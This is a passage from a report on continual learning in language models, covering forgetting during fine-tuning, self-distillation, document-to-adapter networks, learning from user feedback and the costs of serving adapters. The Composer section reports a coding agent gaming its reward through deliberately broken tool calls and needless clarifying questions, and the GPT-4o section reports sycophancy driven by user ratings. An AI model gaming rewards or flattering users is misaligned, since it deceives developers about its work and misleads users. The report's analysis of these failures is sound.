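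Suppose that before training a model gives one correct answer, A, 45 percent of the time and a different correct answer, B, 5 percent of the time. It gives a wrong answer, C, the other half of the time. Idealised reward training removes C and scales up the rest, so the model gives A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. If the human examples all happen to use B, supervised training pushes the model toward B every time. Both versions are now always right, but they are at very different distances from where the model started. Researchers measure this distance as KL divergence:

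KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

For the rewarded model this is 0.9 × log 2 + 0.1 × log 2, or 0.69. For the model that always outputs B it is log(1 / 0.05), or 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reward training ends at the correct behaviour closest to the original model. They suggest that this closeness protects the old abilities.

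In the small image network, KL divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. This was the divergence of the old model from the new, but the opposite direction, used in the formula, did nearly as well. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the image network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning does not come from reward as such. A developer who can find examples close to what the model would have said anyway can use supervised training safely.

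Sparse updates, which change only a few weights, are evidently one way to protect old abilities, but they aren't necessary. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the low-precision numbers used in training, which cause tiny changes to be rounded to zero. When they used more precise numbers, almost all the weights changed and the model performed just as well.

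### A model that teaches itself from examples

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but much office work supplies only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on such examples while keeping the model close to the original. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a question together with an expert's worked answer. Another copy, the student, is given only the question and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The method, called self-distillation fine-tuning, thus trains into the weights what the teacher learns in context from the example.

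On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42 percent of problems by itself and all of them as the teacher, when it could see a worked example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was also only about half that of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Self-distillation on chemistry questions raised the model's score from 32.1 to 70.2 percent, while its average on six older benchmarks slipped from 65.5 to 64.5. Supervised fine-tuning reached 66.2 on chemistry but cut the older average to 53.4. Then training that model to imitate the original raised the older average to 60.2. For tool use and medicine, self-distillation lowered the older average by only 0.1 points. A model trained with self-distillation on all three subjects in turn kept its earlier gains while learning each new subject. Under supervised fine-tuning, performance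 on a subject fell as soon as training moved to the next.

The averages hide some loss of skill, however. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. An accountant would notice if an assistant became less reliable at obeying a formatting rule, even if it had learned a new subject. With supervised fine-tuning, the score was much lower, at 35.3.

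The method also taught the model new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its knowledge ended, the model answered 89 percent of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80. A model that was always given the right article did slightly better, at 91 and 100 percent, so there was little reason to train plain facts into the weights rather than supply the article.

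Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from examples in its context, which suggests it should work better in larger models. In the chemistry test, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Three sizes from one model family are limited evidence of a trend, but the results give some support to the view that the obstacle is practical.

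*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) also offers a theoretical argument for self-distillation, representing reasoning as paths through a graph. In this representation, supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths toward zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a few points on the graph. Experimental results are mixed. *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study from that year in which forgetting increased during repeated training even though the model was learning from its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. They also found it difficult to teach a model a fundamentally different way of responding, such as writing out its reasoning when it had not done so before, since the method keeps the model close to its old behaviour.

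### New subjects and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests directly for this loss of old skills, separating the arrival of new subjects from changes in the world. Its three subjects were tool use, finance and biology, with 500 examples and about 16 updates for each. Self-distillation accumulated skills best and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they began.

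The paper used four monthly copies of Wikipedia to show that the same method corrupts stable facts. After the researchers trained the model on the changes between consecutive copies, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1.

The researchers largely withdraw this evidence in an appendix. Many of the supposed changes were edits to formatting or the order of a list, and nearly correct answers got no credit. The researchers removed the cosmetic edits, wrote new questions and gave partial credit. Self-distillation then did no visible harm to the model's recall of the stable facts, but the model didn't learn the changed ones either. With reinforcement learning, the model scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, without losing the stable facts. The difference between adding a skill and replacing a fact remains, in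 a weaker form, and even the best weight-changing method taught the model only a little. With so few updates, it is hard to tell whether the methods are poorly suited to teaching new facts or needed more training.

### Networks that write adapters

The methods described so far train the model every time something new arrives. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2026) instead trains a second network to produce the adapter directly. The frozen model reads a document, and the second network converts the activations from each layer into the two thin tables of a LoRA adapter. The model can then use the adapter to answer questions about the document without seeing it again. The second network learned to do this from a large collection of documents, by making the model's answers with the adapter match those it gave when it could see the text.

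The base model had 2 billion parameters and the second network 309 million. Making an adapter took less than a second, whereas ordinary training on questions generated from a document took more than 100 seconds. On a standard reading test, the model with an adapter reached 82.5 percent of its score with the document in context. When tested on finding one number hidden in a long text, it was nearly perfect at up to 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000.

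*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. After a network converted a document of up to 4,096 tokens into an adapter, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent without the adapter. The model received the correct preceding text at every step, so the test measures how well the adapter stores a document rather than whether the model can use the document in its work. The researchers work for Interval, the company developing the system, and present commercial uses as a goal.

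Both designs avoid permanent forgetting because the base weights never change. The main tests, however, load one document at a time. To store a longer text, the network makes an adapter for each chunk and joins them, so the combined adapter grows with the text. With rank-8 adapters and a table of 4,096 rows and columns, it would have as many numbers as the table after 256 chunks. A chunk in *Doc-to-LoRA* holds up to 8,000 tokens, so the adapter would reach that size after about two million tokens. An assistant that worked for a year would therefore have to merge or discard some of what it had stored. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their network has learned to treat every later question as one about the document. That would be a problem for an assistant that moves between unrelated clients, though not in a reading test.

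### Fast and slow weights

Google's researchers have tried to avoid the choice between a fixed model and a fully changing one by letting different parts change at different speeds. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights continue to change while the model reads. For each token the model computes a key, which is roughly what to look the information up by, and a value, which is what to store. If M is the memory network, its loss is the squared difference between M(key) and the value, and the basic update is

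M ← (1 − α) M − θ × gradient of the loss

A surprising token produces a large loss and therefore a large change to the memory. The factor α makes older material fade, which makes room for new text. If α were fixed at 0.1, a memory that wasn't refreshed would shrink to about a third of its strength in ten steps, but the model learns to adjust α as it reads. The large main network doesn't change, so it keeps its skills, but so far the model has gained only a better short-term memory.

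Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to weights that update at many different speeds. In its demonstration model, Hope, one block of weights might update every few tokens, the next every few hundred, and another much less often. New material affects the fast blocks at once and the slow blocks only gradually, so one afternoon of unusual work cannot overwrite what the slowest blocks hold. Google's evidence that this reduces forgetting comes from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

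Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, who also worked on the two earlier designs, introduced the "sleep" phase in October 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents it as a way for a model to absorb new facts and improve its reasoning while limiting forgetting. An assistant that runs this phase at night can compare new lessons with old ones before it changes anything important. But transferring the new lessons still updates the slow weights, which carries the same risk to old abilities as any other update. Sleep gives the developer more time to apply a remedy such as replay or self-distillation, and its success depends on how well that remedy works.

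### Loss of plasticity

Even if a network never forgot anything, it could still lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this by training a small image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The network's accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's, even though the later tasks were no harder.

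Part of the explanation is that some units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes its weights so that this input is negative for every image, the unit always outputs zero and its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. In the experiments, the weights also grew larger and the remaining units became less varied over a long series of tasks, whereas a newly initialised network has small random weights and many different units.

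Continual backpropagation gradually restores the network's ability to learn. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are, and occasionally replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. At a rate of one unit in ten thousand per update, a layer of 1,000 units would get a new unit every ten updates. With this change, the network continued to learn new pairs well.

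These experiments measured how well a network learned its latest task, not whether it remembered earlier ones. Learning new tasks this way could even conflict with remembering old ones, because recently active units score higher. For example, a unit needed only for year-end accounts might have a low score by July.

It is much less clear how soon a large language model would lose plasticity. A model can still learn from fine-tuning after the very large number of updates in pre-training, but the pre-training data is thoroughly mixed, so the model doesn't face one new task after another as it would on the job. The language-model experiments on forgetting are too short to settle the question. Each three-stage sequence in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has about 48 updates. Lin and colleagues made around a thousand, but they mainly compared what the model had learned with what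 it had lost, rather than how easily it learned the first and last facts.

### Large models and long sequences

The table puts the main results together. "Older average" is the mean score on six general benchmarks, which stood at 65.5 before training.

| Method | Model | Taught | Learned | Lost | In sequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3B | 1,000 facts | F1 above 0.7 | 89% of score on other questions | About 1,000 updates | Lin and colleagues |
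| LoRA | 1.3B | Same facts | F1 above 0.7 | 71% | About 1,000 updates | Lin and colleagues |
| Sparse memory | 1.3B | Same facts | F1 above 0.7 | 11% | About 1,000 updates | Lin and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 3B | Mathematics, chemistry or tool use | Similar to supervised fine-tuning | Very little | One task | Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7B | Chemistry | 32.1 → 66.2% | Older average down to 53.4 | One task | Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) |
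| Self-distillation | 7B | Chemistry | 32.1 → 70.2% | Down to 64.5 | One task | Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) |
| Self-distillation | 7B | Tool use | 42.9 → 70.6% | Down to 65.4 | One task | Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) |
| Self-distillation | 7B | Medicine | 30.1 → 40.2% | Down to 65.4 | One task | Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) |
| Self-distillation | 8B | Tool use, finance, biology | All at or above starting score | No subject below its starting score | 3 tasks, about 48 updates | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |
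| Reinforcement learning | 8B | Changed facts, cleaned version | 0.17 → 0.22 on last set | Stable facts unchanged | 3 sets, about 48 updates | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 2B | One document | 82.5% of score with document in context | Base weights unchanged | One document | Charakorn and colleagues |
| Internalizer | 284B | One document | Next token 63.4 → 84.9% | Base weights unchanged | One document | Devine and colleagues |
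| Ordinary training | Small image network | 2,000 pairs of objects | 89% on an early pair, 77% on the last | Not measured | 2,000 tasks | Dohare and colleagues |

The only result on a very large model, the Internalizer result, comes from a method that doesn't change the model's own weights. The largest test of a method that does change a language model's weights used 14 billion parameters. Developers do retrain frontier models after pre-training, first on instructions and then by reward, without ruining them. But they do it in a few planned rounds, with the old data available and extensive testing before release. *RL's Razor* says it is unknown whether KL divergence predicts forgetting at the scale of frontier models.

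Many updates are less of a problem than many different tasks. In the medical training, self-distillation typically went through about 20,000 examples twice, in batches of 16 to 64, or roughly 600 to 2,500 updates, and the average score on older skills barely changed. Cursor's frequent updates to Tab add up to many more, but always for the same narrow job. An accounting assistant would need to learn one unrelated task after another, and most of the evidence on language models doing that comes from sequences of three tasks.

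Results from three training stages are weak evidence about what would happen over fifty. Suppose the firm retrained its assistant every week and each round lowered the older average by 0.1 to 1 point, as the separate self-distillation runs did. If the losses added up, the assistant would lose between 5 and 52 points in a year, which would leave it slightly worse at the low end and close to useless at the high end. The losses might instead level off, or later training might repair some of them. Whether they add up matters more than any result in the table, and testing it at small scale would take little computing time. Each stage in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took no more than an hour on a machine with eight chips, so fifty stages would take at most about two days.

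Forgetting therefore looks like a practical obstacle when a small model learns a few skills, because known methods already reduce the damage to about a point. None of these experiments comes close to testing a year of varied work in a frontier model, and a method that succeeds three times may still fail the thirtieth time. The results weaken the form of the technical argument that treats forgetting as an unavoidable effect of changing the weights. They are much weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument or Javed's complaint about missing abstractions, since the models learned chemistry answers and trivia that somebody else already knew. Even the self-distillation method learned from expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and ordinary conversations to future work.

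## Whether everyday use gives a model a signal worth learning from

The models in those experiments learned from expert answers or a reliable reward, but an assistant at work usually has neither. Even if it never forgot anything, it would need a way to tell which parts of its work to repeat and which to change. Companies often have neither a perfect answer for a task nor a complete rubric for grading it, as AI Engineer notes in its summary of a 2026 talk. They do have the reactions of the people who use the work.

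### A contract that closes five months later

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant drafts a supply contract for a client who makes machine parts. The assistant takes about 200 steps, such as reading old contracts, choosing a template and writing forty clauses. The client deletes the clause that caps its own liability, shortens the buyer's payment period from 60 days to 30, and sends the draft on. The deal closes five months later.

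Everyone wanted the deal to close, but the closing shows little about which of the 200 steps helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every step the same credit, so training would make all 200 more likely, including a pointless search and a clause that the client had to repair. Over many contracts these errors cancel out, because harmful steps turn up more often in deals that fail. But if a better clause raises the chance of closing from 60 to 62 percent, the firm would need about 9,300 contracts with the clause and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. Some clauses also matter only if the parties end up in court years later.

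The client's edits arrive much sooner and concern particular clauses, but the reasons for them are unclear. The client may have shortened the payment period because the draft was wrong, or because its finances had changed that week. It may have deleted the liability cap to win this buyer, or made a mistake that a good lawyer would have advised against. An assistant that treated every edit as a correction would learn to leave the cap out of suppliers' contracts.

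Developers often reduce the credit problem by having a model attempt the same task several times. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning, each attempt gets credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of four attempts succeed, the average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. This isn't possible with a live customer. The law firm can send the buyer only one version of the contract. ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, gives the example of a support chat, where nobody can replay the conversation with a different answer to see whether the customer would have been happier.

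Harvey, the legal AI company, gets around this with practice tasks. ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks* describes about 1,750 constructed legal tasks, with eight attempts at a time on each. Such practice can work well. Mercor (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter model on 1,928 office tasks, which raised the model's success rate on a separate set of tasks from 16 to 27 percent. But experts had to write all the training tasks, and Patel says human workers don't need that preparation.

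### Why code completion works

Cursor's Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is the best-documented case of a product that learns from use. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls it the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a service in production. "Online" means the training data comes from people using the current model.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method on the company's blog. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion that the programmer accepts earns 0.75, one that the programmer rejects costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

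0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance is worth −0.15. The best policy is to show suggestions above 25 percent and otherwise stay silent. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code. For each suggestion, training changes the weights in proportion to

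reward × gradient of log P(suggestion | code)

which makes accepted suggestions more likely in similar code and rejected ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the version that is being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can work out the next update. In September 2025 a full cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which is at least 25 million per cycle.

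The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 253, while unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. That would make it easier to concentrate, but the improvement looks more like better judgement about when to make a suggestion than a new ability to write code.

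Tab has almost none of the contract's difficulties. Each suggestion is one short action, and the programmer reacts within seconds, so it is almost always clear what the reaction refers to. Programmers can usually judge a line of code at a glance, and a bad suggestion does them very little harm. Millions of similar situations come up every day, so an occasional careless acceptance has little effect on the average. A contract takes hundreds of steps, its quality may not show for years, and a firm that drafts a few hundred a year can't average out much noise. Auditing, medicine and management are more like drafting contracts than like Tab.

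### From single edits to longer work

Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the system as of March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. For each update, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It checks whether the retrained model has lost any abilities before releasing it, and can complete the whole cycle in about five hours.

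The gains were smaller than Tab's. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses became about 10 percent faster. These figures are Cursor's own and have no margins of error. Small gains could add up if each update kept the benefits of the last, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is noisy and that the model needs large batches of data to make progress.

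Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a request to another program, for instance to read a file). Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. If Cursor hadn't changed the reward, Composer would have edited less and less. A law firm might take some time to notice the same fault in its AI assistant, because a careful lawyer also asks questions before drafting.

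Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without supervision, but also clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. That judgment could help establish whether the work was good, but the step that went wrong will be harder to find. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single reward may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a nonexistent tool and then recovers, that one error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

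### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

A company can have plenty of feedback and still train a worse model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, praising them and their ideas regardless of merit, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how two useful rewards can combine to favour flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest criticism of a business plan 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the criticism and 0.9 for the flattery. Training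 on the main reward alone favours the criticism. If the developer adds the ratings at full weight, the criticism totals 1.3 and the flattery 1.5, so training favours the flattery.

In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A person may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it in six months, but the rating records only the enjoyment. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because the error goes in the same direction each time. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thezvi argued that training on ratings, or on which version users prefer in live comparisons, will push models toward sycophancy.

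OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so this wasn't a clean experiment, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The case is still worrying for anyone who wants models to learn quickly from use. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some testers said before release that the model seemed slightly off, but that good results with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. This was a planned update that people checked, and they would have much less time to object if a system updated itself every hour. The problem also didn't require anyone to deliberately poison the model's training.

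### Trajectory's weekly updates

Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models on customers' feedback, tries to avoid relying on ratings. In *Continual Learning*, a talk published by Sequoia Capital, Karanam, one of the company's founders, calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons "incredibly noisy". He says people using coding agents tend to accept everything and discover only several changes later that something broke. He would rather record edits, undone changes and repeated attempts. He also separates feedback that only shows a failure, such as an insult or an abandoned session, from corrections. Trajectory can penalise the failed behaviour in either case, but only a correction shows what the model should learn to do instead.

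Trajectory retrained models weekly when it launched in May 2026 and wanted to move to hourly updates, or even an update after every interaction, according to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. Customers choose which data to use, and each new version must pass their tests and approval process before release, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, has already built a system with Trajectory to put a newly trained adapter into service within minutes.

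Ronak Malde, Trajectory's chief executive, is more cautious about the label "continual learning" than his company is in its marketing. In *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026), he calls the current stage "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrives continuously but training still happens in batches. He said a complete solution was still far away.

The delay seems a poor reason not to call this continual learning. Most employers would be satisfied with an assistant that improved every Monday because of the previous week's work and kept both its new and old abilities. It matters more whether ordinary use produces the improvement. Trajectory's most concrete result comes from a benchmark of legal tasks. ZenML (2026) reports that in less than a day, Trajectory raised the share of held-out tasks that an Nvidia model fully passed from zero to 5.8 percent. This shows that the training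 works on difficult legal material, but it doesn't measure how much a law firm's model gains from a week of its lawyers' corrections. Until that is measured, Trajectory has a working system for continual learning, but outsiders can't judge its effect on everyday work.

### Getting more from each correction

Cursor and Trajectory both now address credit assignment with a form of self-distillation, in which one copy of the model is trained to match another copy that has extra information. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the error. The copy without the reminder is trained to match the copy with it at that step only, while the usual reward still covers the whole task.

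Malde compares an ordinary reward to an essay returned with a grade of 87 out of 100 and no comments. A hint adds the comments. Training with a hint needs only one attempt, so in principle it suits a contract that the firm will draft only once. If the client explains that it never accepts payment later than 30 days, the firm could give that explanation to the teacher copy and train the assistant on the payment clause without changing how it drafts the other 39.

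But a person or program still has to find the right step and write a good hint. Cursor's software can check which tools exist, but the law firm may not know why the client changed the clause. A hint can also reveal too much. Malde describes a teacher that had the answer to a mathematics problem and taught the student to work backward from it, even though the student wouldn't normally have the answer. Similarly, the assistant might learn to write 30 days into every contract instead of asking each client about payment. Trajectory uses another model to rewrite hints so that they suggest where to look without giving the answer, which Malde says works fairly well.

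Trajectory found that training also became unstable on long tasks, with 50 to 100 tool calls, at around 120 billion parameters. The student had often strayed so far from what the teacher would have done that the teacher's corrections pushed it to change course at every step, and it learned to fill its work with words like "wait" and "maybe". Trajectory now gives less weight to steps where the student and teacher disagree too much. Malde reports that a 120-billion-parameter model trained with these fixes did better on long office tasks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but he gives no scores.

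Another approach is to have the model write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, does this with a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains on them through an adapter. SEAL then tests the model on the passage without showing the text, and rewards it for writing material that led to better answers. Over many rounds, the model gets better at writing this material. This is close to Patel's idea of a model that turns a passing remark into practice problems for itself.

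A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the passages alone answered 33.5 percent of questions correctly, hardly better than with no training. Trained with SEAL's material, it reached 47.0 percent, slightly more than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a separate test on a small set of simple visual puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model that chose its own training settings and examples succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before it had learned to choose them well.

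Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as they trained it on new ones, though they used none of the known remedies for forgetting. For learning from everyday use, the need for a test is a more serious limitation. SEAL could learn what to write because every passage came with questions that had known answers. It gets more out of each example, but someone still has to supply a way to check whether the model learned the right thing, and a client's edit doesn't come with test questions.

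### Missing data or a missing method

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that continual learning is essentially solved for a narrow task that comes up thousands of times, such as summarising documents. A company can keep collecting data and retrain when conditions change, which is "engineering, not research". Baseten considers the problem unsolved for work like an employee's, which involves many tasks that nobody could list in advance and instructions that may be given once but must be followed from then on. Baseten has a commercial interest in narrow models, but the distinction is useful. Cursor's results fit it well, since the measured gains were larger on Tab's single task than on Composer's varied ones.

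Poor data collection explains part of the problem. Karanam says many companies record an agent's main actions but throw away the details of its tool calls, and that tools often return only "Done", which leaves no record of what happened. Money and ordinary engineering can fix that, and can also make some feedback much clearer. The law firm's assistant could ask why the client deleted the liability cap, as a junior lawyer would. A one-sentence answer could be more useful than a thousand ratings, and the assistant could save it in a note without changing its weights.

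Better records alone would not solve credit assignment, but known methods can handle it where a program or an expert can check individual steps. Where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until years later, people have trouble too. Doctors and investors, for example, draw the wrong lessons from single outcomes. If the information isn't there for anyone to learn from, the problem should not count as a technical barrier for AI.

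When everyday use does provide useful information, current methods compare less well with people. Human support agents learn from a customer's reaction without replaying the conversation, as ZenML notes in its account of Applied Compute, another company working on learning from use. A trainee develops judgement from a few hundred corrections a year, whereas Tab handles at least 25 million requests between updates. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a partner's comment contains far more information than a rejected line of code. But a trainee can also work out that one comment applies to leases as well as loans, and to this partner but not the next. SEAL and self-distillation extract more from a single example, but neither has been shown to judge reliably how far a lesson should extend. That looks like a technical barrier for varied work with few corrections, and collecting more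 data can get around it only in jobs where the same lesson comes up often enough.

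## What it costs to run models that keep changing

Even when ordinary use supplies good feedback, someone has to pay to update the model's weights with it, check the updated model and serve it to the customer. The Astral Codex Ten reader who blamed economics gave these costs as one reason companies don't bother with continual learning, since each customer would need its own copy of the model. Some of these costs are lower than that reader supposed.

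### Why one shared model is cheap

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single user the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. For example, if a model's 8 billion weights occupy 16 GB and the chip reads 2,000 GB a second, reading them all takes 8 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 125 tokens a second. If 64 users send requests at the same time, the chip can read the weights once for all of them and produce up to 8,000 tokens a second, so each token costs about a sixty-fourth as much. The saving stops growing once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

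This works only because the 64 users share the same weights. If each had a separately fine-tuned copy, the provider would need 1,024 GB of memory and would have to read all of it to produce the same 64 tokens.

Adapters keep most of the saving. Consider a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or 67.1 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which together have

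2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144

numbers, or 0.39 percent of the original. The share is 2r / n for a square table with n rows and rank r, so adapters are relatively larger in small models. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives about 1 percent of the model's size as typical. At that size, 64 adapters for the 8-billion-weight model would add about 10 GB to the original 16 GB.

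Customers can still share a batch. As *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes, the server runs all their requests through the base weights together, computes each customer's small correction, or adapter, separately, and adds it to the result. Similarly, *ALTO* (2026) trains several customers' adapters with a single pass through the frozen base.

### Where adapters match full training

The savings from adapters would not be worthwhile if adapters learned much less than full training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the step size for each. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full training and reached the same final loss. Their best step size was about ten times larger than for full training. To match full training,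 adapters also had to cover all the layers, especially the ones that hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with as many trainable weights.

A rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines explains this by how little information the adapter has to store. If each attempt earns a single reward for success or failure, the model learns about one bit from it. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights to store them in.

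Adapters fell behind when the training data exceeded their capacity. They kept learning, but more slowly. In some experiments they also performed worse with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

A rough calculation suggests that capacity is a problem for an adapter that has to memorise everything an assistant produces, but hardly for one that stores only the lessons. Networks can store about two bits per weight after very long training, and a language model needs about one bit per token to memorise ordinary text. A rank-16 adapter with 48 million weights could therefore hold about 96 million bits, or some 96 million tokens. An assistant that produced five million tokens a day, as in the example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, would fill it in 19 days. If the assistant learned only whether each of ten tasks a day had gone well, it would collect fewer than 4,000 bits in a year.

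Training an adapter also takes less computation than full training. For a square table with n rows, full training takes about 3n² multiplications per token: n² to calculate the output, n² to pass the error back and n² to work out the changes to the weights. An adapter of rank r replaces the last step with a much smaller one, for a total of 2n² + 6nr. With 8,192 rows and rank 16, the total is 135 million multiplications instead of 201 million, or 67 percent as many. Full training also typically needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it.

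Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in these results. Founder Park reports a similar claim from Mind Lab, another company with an interest in such results. Mind Lab says it used reinforcement learning to train adapters on a trillion-parameter model with about a tenth of the computing that full training would take. Neither result shows that an adapter can keep learning for a year. *LoRA Without Regret* measured how well a model learned a fixed dataset, and didn't track what happened to its older skills over a series of unrelated updates.

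### Serving many adapters at once

Separate adapters slow a server down. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with batches of 256 requests. When the number of different adapters in the batch rose from 8 to 128, the time per token rose by a factor of about 2.2, from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

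Much of this was waste, because the serving software reserved enough blocks of work, each covering 16 requests, for every adapter to handle the whole batch. An adapter with ten requests was given sixteen blocks when it needed only one. Reserving only what the busiest adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28 percent when there were 128 of them. Li and colleagues then also switched off each adapter partway through the answer and let the base model finish. On a set of medical questions, dropping the adapter after one token of the answer skipped 92 percent of the adapter work and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but accuracy fell much more on mathematics. When they chose the switch-off point for each task, their system handled up to three times as many requests as the standard software, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average.

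*Scute* (2026) reports that a single workstation chip served between 64 and 1,024 simulated customers, each with an adapter on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Founder Park says that Fireworks AI already hosts hundreds of adapters on one base model and picks the right one for each request. Adapters do take up memory that the model also needs for the text it is working on, and small adapters run more slowly when they share a batch with large ones. Still, giving every customer a different version now only about doubles a provider's serving costs, and better software is reducing that increase.

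### When an update pays for itself

A frozen model that relies on its context has a running cost too. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes start-ups betting that training frequently used information into a model will be cheaper than having the model reread it in every session.

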